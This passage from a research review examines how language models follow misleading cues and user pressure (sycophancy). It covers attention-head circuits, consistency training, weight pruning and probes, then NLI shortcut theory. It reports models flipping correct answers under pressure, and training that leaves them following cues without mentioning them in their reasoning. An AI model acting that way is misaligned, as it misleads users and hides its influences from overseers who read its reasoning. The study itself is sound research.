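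The finding also has limits. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads. The same heads contributed only modestly to sycophancy when models answered in their own words. When a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn, patching the circuit prevented 75% of retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama. Almost all of these tests measured a single answer letter with no reasoning before it, so they provide little evidence about how a cue enters a long chain of thought.

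### Where the circuit comes from

*Many Biases, One Circuit* found this circuit already present in pretrained models. If assistant training had created it, a developer could have hoped to prevent it. When Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the assistant version, the assistant followed cues about as often as before. So those weights don't explain why assistants and pretrained models differ in cue following.

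An earlier paper by some of the same researchers had reached a different conclusion. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained models with their assistant versions on identical prompts. In four of the five families, the pretrained model switched from a correct answer to the cued one no more than 4% as often as the assistant did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the pretrained model switched 11 times and the assistant about 5,950 times.

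The later paper attributes most of this gap to the prompt format. Pretrained models have not learned the markers that separate a user's turns from an assistant's. Four of the six that Gupta and colleagues tested could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon when given a cue. In plain text, which both pretrained and assistant-trained models can read, pretrained models often followed cues, and assistant training reduced cue following in four of six model families.

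Very little fine-tuning was enough to make the model follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The resulting model followed cues at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples, and patching the eight heads restored 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect on the model's answers.

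Later training can also strengthen the circuit. In two model families with public checkpoints, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, the final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. That stage rewarded verifiably correct answers and had nothing to do with cues. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. The swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level. A developer who removes cue following and then continues training may therefore have to test for it again.

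### The same heads after consistency training

Gupta and colleagues tested whether consistency training disables this circuit by patching it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT. Patching the circuit corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, about as much as in the original models. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. If training had disabled the circuit, patching it should not have corrected the remaining errors.

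The patching result is good evidence that the route survives, but it comes from the cases in which the fix failed, and most of those involved held-out cues. The result would look much the same if training had closed the route for suggested answers and left it open for everything else. To find out how the successful cases differ, Gupta and colleagues copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model one block of layers at a time and counted how many of the fixes each block reproduced.

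ACT and AttCT mainly changed the model upstream of the circuit. Copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the fixes, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. The same was true of BCT in Gemma. In Llama, copying the layers after the circuit reproduced a quarter of BCT's fixes, so some of its effect came from those layers. The test can't locate RMCT's fix, because RMCT also changed weights outside the attention layers.

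Attention to the cue fits this account, though less closely than expected. In Gemma, on questions that ACT or AttCT had fixed, the reader heads attended about 20% less to the trained cue than before. On questions where the cue still worked, their attention fell by 2% or less. Across all questions, it fell by 11% to 14%, much less than the 30% that Gupta and colleagues had predicted. These figures are only correlations, because a head's attention to a letter partly depends on the answer the model is about to give.

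If training mainly changes the processing before the shared circuit, that could explain why the model doesn't resist every cue equally. Training may weaken the signal reaching the circuit from suggestions placed before the question, while the signal from a planted reply or a solved example still gets through early processing that training didn't change. The layer test doesn't prove this, because it didn't compare the early processing of different cues, but the explanation fits the weaker transfer to held-out cues and the poor results for cues placed after the answer options.

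It could also explain the lack of selectivity. In a separate experiment on the original Gemma-2-2B, Gupta and colleagues cut attention to a suggested answer by 90% in every layer. This removed 75% of the cue following when the suggestion was wrong and 76% of the accuracy gain when it was right. In a smaller test on Llama, the corresponding figures were 85% and 60%. Reducing attention to a suggestion weakens its influence whether it is right or wrong, and consistency training appears to do something similar.

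A circuit that is still intact might recover during later training. Gupta and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning each consistency-trained model for 125 steps on harmless instruction data. Cue following rose in every model, and in Gemma the four methods lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But cue following also rose in the original model after the same fine-tuning. After subtracting that rise, they found no clear relapse for any method on Gemma, and the largest relapse on Llama, for ACT, was also within the variation between runs. The improvement seems to be about as durable as the model's other behavior, at least over short further training.

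### Whether BCT and ACT change the same thing

Two earlier papers concluded that BCT and ACT work differently inside the model. Irpan and colleagues, who call them "mechanistically different solutions", tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. BCT made the model's activations on the wrapped and clean prompts less similar, even though it trained the model to respond the same way to both. ACT made the activations more similar but hardly reduced the BCT loss.

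Gautam and colleagues compared the average change that each method makes to a model's activations. For method $m$ and component $c$ of the network, the change is

$$\Delta_c^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_c^{(m)}(x) - h_c^{(0)}(x)\big]$$

where $h_c^{(m)}(x)$ is the trained model's activation at the last token of prompt $x$, and $h_c^{(0)}(x)$ is the original model's. On 300 questions with suggested answers, ACT, AttCT and MLPCT changed the activations in similar directions. BCT's change was unrelated to theirs in the attention and feed-forward outputs, and it pointed the opposite way in deeper layers.

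The residual stream is the running sum to which every layer adds its output. When Gautam and colleagues blocked the trained change in this stream at any one of the middle layers, almost the entire effect disappeared for all four methods, including BCT. Copying a single middle-layer activation from a model trained on its internals into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the original had given the suggested answer and the trained model had not. By the last token, though, a middle layer may already contain the model's choice of answer. If so, the copy would transfer the answer itself and show little about how training produced it.

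These results are compatible with the circuit surviving training, because two methods can push activations in different directions and still both reduce how strongly a cue reaches the same heads. Gupta and colleagues make this point about the earlier comparisons, which measured training curves and average directions but didn't test the circuit. Some of BCT's average change may also have little to do with cues, since BCT trains a model on complete responses. That explanation is less likely for the three internal methods, because the pattern they shared was absent from a control model that Gautam and colleagues trained with generic fine-tuning.

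For a developer, the difference between BCT and ACT would matter most if the two blocked different cues. The held-out results show little sign of this, except that models followed arguments more often after BCT and somewhat less often after ACT. Gautam and colleagues also tried combining consistency methods by interleaving them or applying them one after another, and report negative results.

### Separate directions for separate cues

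The July paper by Gupta and colleagues seems harder to reconcile with a single circuit. For each cue type, they collected a model's activations at the last token of prompts where the cue changed a correct answer ("flipped") and prompts where it didn't ("resisted"). The direction for that cue is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flip}} - \mu_{\text{resist}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flip}} - \mu_{\text{resist}} \rVert}$$

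The researchers used each direction as a probe, ranking new prompts by how far their activations lie along it. On question sets not used to compute the direction, the probability that a flipped prompt ranked above a resisted one averaged 0.69 to 0.82 across the five assistants, where 0.5 is chance. They also intervened by subtracting the direction from the activations, at a strength that preserved at least 90% of correct answers. This corrected 7% to 20% of cue-induced errors, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

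If all cues shared one representation, their directions should be similar. They were partly similar in Qwen, where the directions for suggested answers, irrelevant facts, wrongly labeled examples and black squares had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with one another (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). In Llama, the same four averaged 0.07. The directions for a suggested answer and a planted earlier answer were somewhat opposed in Llama, with a similarity of −0.25, although the two cues seem closely related.

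Yet a direction computed from one cue still worked against others. The table shows the share of cue-induced errors that each intervention corrected.

| Direction subtracted | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another cue's, on average | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Using another cue's direction worked about three quarters as well as using the cue's own. The Llama figures warrant some caution because the intervention was five times as strong as the one that preserved 90% of correct answers, so it may have disturbed the model more broadly. The Qwen figures come from an intervention strength that met the 90% criterion.

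The two papers also measure different things, which may explain much of the apparent conflict. Patching compares a question with a cue to the same question without it. The July directions compare questions where the model follows the cue with questions where it doesn't, so they capture any difference between the two sets. Those differences could include the model's uncertainty or the questions' topics, both of which could vary with the cue. Different cues could therefore pass through the same heads and still leave different average traces at the end of the prompt. This seems to happen in Llama, which has both the shared heads and the nearly unrelated directions.

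For held-out cues, the interventions are more informative than the similarity between directions. A direction could work on another cue's errors even when the two cues' directions had low similarity, so a developer can't rule out transfer by comparing directions. High similarity doesn't prove transfer either. The July paper also mentions a pilot in which models reasoned before answering. The directions were much weaker and had little in common with those from direct answers.

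### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested for shared machinery by deleting part of it. They collected 512 cases in which a model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or unsupported doubt. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss $\ell$ on those responses, and so make the responses less likely:

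$$S(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right]$$

They protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores to zero, or about one weight in ten million. The table gives the percentage of answers that the user's pressure changed, before and after the weights were set to zero. The forms of pressure in every row but the first were not used to choose the weights.

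| Form of pressure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in the weight selection | 57.4 → 37.5 | 51.3 → 29.4 |
| More realistic paraphrases | 54.2 → 35.7 | 53.5 → 31.6 |
| The user wants a certain answer | 57.7 → 38.7 | 73.6 → 36.0 |
| The user challenges the model's answer | 84.7 → 48.6 | 38.1 → 14.8 |
| The user gives a reason for a wrong answer | 89.7 → 55.4 | 72.1 → 45.5 |

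The targeted deletion removed at least a third of the effect in nearly every row, while deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. The targeted deletion was not generally less effective against new kinds of pressure. This is broader transfer than consistency training usually achieves, but all the pressure came from a user, and the examples used to choose the weights already included challenges after the model had answered. The "reasons" were also weak, such as a claim that the wording rules out the other choices.

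The transfer did not extend to other behaviors also called sycophancy. Pruning did not make the models less positive on average about a user's poems, arguments and mathematics, and it hardly changed how often they validated a user's feelings or framing. So the removed weights seem to support changing a factual answer in response to a claim, which is narrower than pleasing the user.

The deleted weights also help the models use correct information from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues tested the pruned models on claims from sources described as reliable, such as textbooks and experts. In Llama, deleting the weights reduced the effect of a correct claim from such a source by about half, measured in log-odds, and the effect of a user's wrong claim by about a third. In Qwen, the reductions were about a quarter and two fifths, respectively. When they repeated the weight selection using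 only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. That overlap is substantial, but well below the 70% to 85% shared by two selections from different samples of sycophantic examples. The pruned models mostly kept their general abilities, although Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU.

A probe in the same study transferred less well than the pruning. Shapira and colleagues trained it to recognise sycophantic responses to a user's wrong suggestion in a single message, and it was more than 98% accurate on new questions, paraphrases and a new dataset. When the user challenged an answer or gave a reason, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 52%, which is about chance. It still ranked a sycophantic response above a non-sycophantic one 75% to 82% of the time, so its scores still contained much of the information, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Both failures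 occurred in multi-turn conversations, and the change of format may have contributed as much as the new kind of pressure. A developer using such a probe to watch for unfamiliar cues would need examples of those cues to recalibrate it.

### When the model stops mentioning the cue

A model's written reasoning is the easiest thing to inspect, but consistency training can make it less informative. BCT trains a model to reproduce a response to the clean prompt. That response never mentions a cue because the clean prompt has none, so the model learns to leave cues out of its reasoning as well as to resist them. If it learns to omit cues better than it learns to resist them, it will still follow some cues but no longer say so.

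Imran and colleagues tested for this in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B after training them on arguments for a wrong option. For questions where adding a cue had switched the answer to the cued option, they measured the share of responses containing text that would make no sense without the cue. BCT substantially lowered this share in both models, on the trained cue and on average across the five held-out cues. A control trained only on clean prompts did not account for the drop.

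RMCT, which rewards only the final answer, did not significantly reduce mentions of any held-out cue in either model, and in GPT-OSS-20B those mentions rose on average. GPT-OSS-20B did mention the trained cue less often after RMCT. Rewarding outcomes can still shape the reasoning indirectly, for example if the model accepts an argument mostly in the responses where it discusses it.

The measure has a weakness that could exaggerate the effect of BCT. On questions this hard, some answers switch to the cued option by chance, and the model has less reason to mention a cue that didn't influence its answer. Suppose the cue causes 40 switches and chance causes 10, and the model mentions the cue in half of the 40 and none of the 10. The measured share of switches in which the model mentions the cue is then 20 out of 50, or 40%. If training cuts the switches caused by the cue to 10 and changes nothing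 else, the share falls to 5 out of 20, or 25%, even though the model still mentions the cue in half of the switches it caused.

This can't easily explain the whole difference between the methods. In Llama, RMCT reduced switching on held-out cues about as much as BCT did, so it should have produced a similar artificial drop, but it didn't. The measure also counts any engagement with the cue, even if the response never admits that the cue affected the answer. A reader who didn't know what to look for would notice fewer cases than the measure records, both before and after training.

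Imran and colleagues tested only BCT and RMCT, but the same risk applies to other methods that penalise differences from the clean response, such as on-policy consistency training. After such training, a model's failure to mention a cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect. Asking the same question with and without the cue is still a valid test, but only for cues the tester has thought to try.

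## When theory expects robustness to one feature to bring robustness to another

Consistency training usually reduced the influence of held-out cues slightly, although its objectives involve only the trained cue. Debiasing against one MNLI shortcut barely changed models' reliance on the other. Several theoretical papers define robustness for one named feature at a time, so under their definitions, robustness to one feature does not imply robustness to another. Predicting transfer requires a further assumption, such as that both features influence the answer through the same mechanism, or that the model can already do the task without either.

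### Invariance to a named feature

A review that calls Mexican food tasty should get the same sentiment score if it says "Indian" instead. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this intuition into a definition. Let $Z$ be something that shouldn't matter, here the cuisine, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and nothing else had changed. Counterfactual invariance to the cuisine then means that a model $f$ gives the same output whichever version it reads:

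$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Researchers rarely have both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what pattern an invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on how the data arose. Suppose the task is to predict how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and $Z$ is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Books may attract both warmer reviews and more generous voters, which links sentiment to votes without either causing the other. An invariant model's predictions are then independent of sentiment, written $f(X) \perp Z$. If the task is instead to predict a film's star rating, and $Z$ is its genre, the label causes the text, because reviewers write to explain their rating. An invariant model's predictions are then independent of genre only among films with the same rating, written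 $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

The two conditions generally conflict, so enforcing the wrong one can do harm. In MNLI, as in the film ratings, the label causes the text, because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and grouped the examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation. Penalizing violations of the second condition improved accuracy on the worst group, but penalizing violations of the first did not. On Amazon reviews where the label also causes the text, the penalty based on the first condition made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than ordinary training did. Even a model that satisfies the right condition may not be invariant.

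Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, and readers may find the detail helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment must ignore everything sentiment influences, including the detail, even if detail predicts helpfulness in every setting.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the analysis to several features at once. A feature may be independent of the label, be an effect of it, share a cause with it, or be linked to it by how the data were selected. They prove that no single independence condition is valid in all four cases, so any method built on one fixed condition must fail on some dataset. They illustrate this with images of digits in which colour depends on the label and rotation varies independently. The table gives accuracy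 on test images where one or both features follow a new pattern.

| Method | Colour changes | Rotation changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| A condition chosen for each feature | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

None of the 14 existing methods Kaur and colleagues tried reached 50%, the score expected from guessing, when both features changed. Their own method did, but it requires someone to specify how each feature relates to the label. They acknowledge that it can't remove the influence of a feature that nobody recorded. They also tuned every method on validation data with the same distribution as the test data, which a developer worried about unknown shifts wouldn't have.

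Consistency training avoids the choice between conditions because the developer has both the clean and the wrapped version of every prompt. A developer with only chat logs would have to choose. Suppose users suggest the correct option out of four 70% of the time, an assistant is right 90% of the time whatever they suggest, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will agree about 64% of the time because both are usually right. A penalty that forced the assistant's answers to be independent of users' suggestions would reduce agreement to about 25%, and the assistant could comply only by answering less accurately.

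Having both versions of a prompt still ensures invariance only to the change that separates them. Pres and colleagues write the goal as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, where $g$ might add a user's opinion to the prompt $x$. This places no constraint on a different change $g'$, such as planting an earlier reply. Invariance extends automatically only to combinations of the changes it already covers. If adding either of two remarks to any prompt doesn't change the answer, adding both doesn't either, since $f(g_1(g_2(x))) = f(g_2(x)) = f(x)$. Invariance to users' suggestions therefore doesn't automatically extend to a planted reply or a black square, because no combination of suggestions produces either one.

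A model whose answer depended only on the question would resist every cue and meet the training condition perfectly. A model that ignored everything above the question would also meet that condition perfectly. The position tests by Gupta and colleagues suggest that ACT and AttCT produced something closer to the second model.

### Whether every simple correlation is spurious

If theory could identify shortcuts without a list, debiasing might cover the unknown ones too. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a rule that would do this in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also be sarcastic or follow "not". In their ideal data, $p(y \mid x_i)$ would be the same for every label $y$ and word $x_i$. No word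 by itself would help predict the label, so a model would have to learn how words combine.

They also explain why real data falls short. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer who thinks of an example with word $i$ and the less expected label discards it with probability $r_i$. The expected label's share among the examples with that word is then

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}$$

If the writer discards half of the unexpected examples, the share is two thirds. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't lower it and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test statistic,

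$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the label's observed share among $n$ appearances of the word and $p_0$ is the share expected with no correlation, one third in SNLI. A word that appears ten times and accompanies one label in six of them has a $z$ of only 1.8. A word that appears 10,000 times and accompanies one label 36% of the time has a $z$ of 5.7, enough to pass their strict cutoff of about 5.

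By this test, a very large number of words in SNLI are clues to the label. For example, "for" and "to" lean towards neutral, while "there" and "near" lean towards entailment. A model trained on SNLI had learned such clues. When given only one word as input, it assigned 8 to 15 points more probability to the associated label for the 50 words with the strongest correlations than for the 50 with the weakest. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in real sentences.

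Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that a feature can correlate with a label without being a harmful shortcut. Suppose a site's reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews are positive. "Pizza" and "delicious" both predict praise, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "delicious" to "disappointing" reverses it. The pizza correlation could easily reverse on another site, but the correlation for "delicious" would break down only if the word changed its meaning or writers began to negate it much more often.

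Conversely, a word can affect sentiment without predicting it on its own. If reviewers wrote "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, neither the verb nor the adjective alone would predict sentiment, but changing either one would flip it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying which correlations threaten robustness requires knowledge of the task. This is a problem for dealing with unknown shortcuts, because statistics alone can produce a list of candidates but can't be used to tell which of them are harmful.

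Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the premise that any word can mislead a model but argue that balancing single words doesn't solve the problem. For example, a training set could label "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, so that every word appears once with each label. A model can still memorize the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing the pairs as well would require "very good" to be negative as often as positive, which would leave the model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove every shortcut and still preserve meaning.

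They also doubt that anyone should want such data. People usually like getting gifts, and a reader with no other information should assume so. Balancing the data to break that association would remove a sensible default along with the shortcut.

This objection applies to cues. In BCT's original recipe, the cue points to a random option, so it carries no information about the correct answer and meets the competency standard exactly. Real users are presumably right more often than a random pick. Training on random cues keeps the model from learning to trust suggestions blindly, but it doesn't teach the model when a suggestion deserves trust. When the context provides too little information, Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer that a model abstain or ask for clarification. An assistant can do that in conversation, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for it.

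Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) applied the competency idea in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They generated new inference pairs and kept only those that didn't add to the strongest correlations. BERT gained up to 13.3 points on HANS and up to 2.8 on tests for hypothesis clues. Neither gain counts as transfer, because the features they balanced included both word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. On a broader set of adversarial tests, which comes closer to measuring transfer, the average gain was at most 4.2 points. The new training sets were also 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as the originals, which may account for some of the improvement.

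### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

"Ignore the feature" is good advice for a film director's name and bad advice for the word "not". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities. For an example with label $y$ that contains feature $x_i$, the probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. For an example that lacks the feature and has another label, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce $y$:

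$$PN = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$PS = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

Here $Y(\cdot)$ is the label the example would have after the change, with the rest of the text held fixed. Replacing "Spielberg" in a film review doesn't change the review's sentiment, and adding the name doesn't create any, so both probabilities are low and the name is irrelevant. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise that says the differential compounds to a hefty sum. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary there, although many sentences with "not" don't contradict anything.

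Word overlap is also necessary in this sense. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and makes the pair neutral. A model has to check which words the hypothesis shares with the premise to tell whether it follows, and goes wrong only when it relies on that check alone.

Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap in MNLI pairs with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" that they added to the end of hypotheses and that usually accompanied the neutral label. They first balanced the labels among examples with and without each feature, so that neither feature predicted the answer. A RoBERTa model trained only on examples with "!!" did about equally well on examples without it. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. High-overlap and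 low-overlap pairs require different skills. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, and low-overlap ones often depend on facts, such as that northern Canada is cold.

Then they erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly, while erasing overlap caused a large drop on the high-overlap pairs that aren't entailments, which are the examples debiasing aims to fix. This suggests why Mendelson and Belinkov found shortcuts easier to read from debiased models, since a model that compares sentences properly still has to represent which words they share. Balancing the data did make the irrelevant "!!" much harder to read, but product of experts had only a small effect and debiased focal loss had none.

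A model may also fail a challenge set for reasons other than overlap, because a tester who changes the label while keeping overlap high has to change something else. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailed pairs in MNLI's own development set. Some of HANS's difficulty therefore comes from constructions, such as passives, that are rare in MNLI.

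A user's suggestion on an exam question is the same kind of feature as "Spielberg", because deleting "I think the answer is A" doesn't change which option is correct. A model can therefore ignore the suggestion without losing information it needs to answer, which is consistent with the small effect of BCT on GPT-3.5's clean accuracy. But the classification depends on the task. When the user asks the assistant to repeat a mistaken sentence as written, the mistake is part of the task, and GPT-3.5 got worse at this after BCT.

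It is reasonable to train a model to ignore a cue that is irrelevant to the correct answer, but the cue's irrelevance doesn't predict whether training on other cues will transfer to it. All eight held-out cues that Chua and colleagues tested are irrelevant, yet their BRR ratios ranged from 0.29 to 0.95.

The distinction also affects testing. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the answer stays the same, and sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the answer. Comparing clean and wrapped prompts is an invariance test, so a model that always answers D would pass. It would fail a sensitivity test that changes one number in a maths question so that a different option becomes correct.

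### A small model of shared gain

The calculation below uses invented numbers to show what kind of change inside a model would produce transfer. Suppose a model adds up the support for each option and picks the highest total. On some question, the evidence puts the right option ahead of a wrong one by $e = 2$ units. A cue $k$ adds $g\,w_k$ units to the wrong option, where $w_k$ is the cue's own weight and $g$ is a gain that all cues share. The model follows the cue if

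$$g\,w_k > e$$

Before training, $g$ is 1, the trained cue's weight is 3, and a held-out cue's weight is 2.5, so the model follows both cues. Training can stop the model from following the trained cue in at least two ways.

| Change | Trained cue adds | Held-out cue adds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.5 | Follows both |
| Shared gain falls to 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | Resists both |
| Only the trained cue's weight falls, to 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | Resists the trained cue, follows the other |

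The last two rows have the same training loss and the same result on a test with the trained cue, so the objective does not favour the shared gain.

Lowering the gain also weakens cues that point to the correct answer. Suppose the model gets a different question wrong by 1 unit without a cue, and the user suggests the correct option. Before training, the suggestion adds 3 units, so the model answers correctly by a margin of 2. With the gain at 0.3, the suggestion adds only 0.9, and the model stays wrong by 0.1. A correct held-out cue adds 0.75, which is also too little. If only the trained cue's weight had fallen, the correct held-out cue would still add 2.5, and the model would answer correctly.

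The evidence on real assistants supports a mixture of the two changes. Gupta and colleagues found that several types of cue act through the same few attention heads, so something like a shared gain could exist. In their consistency-training paper, they suggest that all four methods reduce this circuit's influence on the answer. Chua and colleagues point out that a pattern in solved examples plausibly misleads a model by a different mechanism than a user's claim does. Still, training on claims reduced the influence of such patterns more than self-training did.

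A lower shared gain doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the trained cue lost much more influence than the others, and a suggestion regained its influence when it moved to the end of the prompt. Suppose the shared gain falls to 0.7 and the trained cue's own weight also falls, from 3 to 1.3. The trained cue then adds about 0.9 units and the held-out cue adds 1.75. If the right option's lead varies evenly between 0 and 4 units across questions, the model follows the trained cue on 75% of questions before training and 23% after, but its rate of following the held-out cue falls only from 62.5% to 44%. This roughly matches the pattern in the real tests. It also implies that transfer should help most on questions where the right option already has a fairly strong lead, and fail where it is barely ahead.

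We can't tell from the loss of selectivity which change occurred, because a correct trained cue loses influence in either case. Gupta and colleagues found that the loss is not an artefact of how they measured it. For cues placed before the options, correct cues lost at least 82% as much influence as wrong ones on every scale they tried, including log-odds, the scale closest to the units used here. But the only correct cues they tested were suggested answers. Testing correct held-out cues would be more informative, since a fall in the shared gain predicts that those cues lose influence too.

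Debiasing studies offer little evidence that robustness to one feature brings robustness to another. Training against clues in the hypothesis barely changed HANS scores, and in the UrbanCars images, suppressing one shortcut strengthened the other. The clearest transfer in this literature, from swapped subjects and objects to relative clauses, probably came from a grammatical ability BERT already had.

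### How the two problems differ

An assistant often already has the ability it needs, as its answer to the prompt without the cue shows, whereas a natural language inference model had to learn its task from the same biased data that taught it the shortcut. This makes robustness to one cue more likely to transfer to others in assistants, because answering the question on its merits is the right response to almost every cue.

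However, being able to answer a question is not enough to make a model ignore cues. Gupta and colleagues counted wrong-cue errors only on questions that the model could answer, yet most cue following remained after BCT when the cues were held out of training.

The other obvious advantage is being able to delete the cue, which supplies a training target without labels and makes the model less likely to switch to another shortcut. But deletion doesn't extend the fix to other cues, because a developer can delete a cue only after thinking of it. Training the model to copy the answer given without the cue also preserves that answer's faults, and Africa and Mani describe conditions under which consistency training makes them worse.

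A deletable cue may even encourage a narrow fix. A model can easily avoid a suggestion by skipping the part of the prompt where it appears, but it can't avoid word overlap this way because the overlap is spread across the whole sentence pair. The distractor sentences added to SQuAD are therefore a closer precedent for cues than HANS, which tests word overlap. Those sentences were also separate passages that a tester could delete without changing the answer, and the fix depended on their position until researchers varied it in training.

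As with word overlap, a developer can't delete the order of two texts, but could still train the model to give the same verdict in both orders, which is an invariance in Pres and colleagues' sense. But neither order is the clean version, so the method would need a rule for choosing which verdict to copy when the two differ.

Cues also have more in common with one another than MNLI's shortcuts do. Most cues favour a particular option, so they have to affect the same final choice, whereas a model has to detect quite different things to use negation in the hypothesis and overlap with the premise. This similarity is probably the strongest structural reason to expect that making an assistant robust to one cue will bring some robustness to others.

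Such transfer has a drawback, because cues may also carry correct information. If training lowers a gain shared by users' suggestions, textbooks and earlier answers, then the better robustness transfers to other misleading cues, the more correct information the model loses from sources that never appeared in training. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar loss when they deleted the weights behind sycophantic answers.
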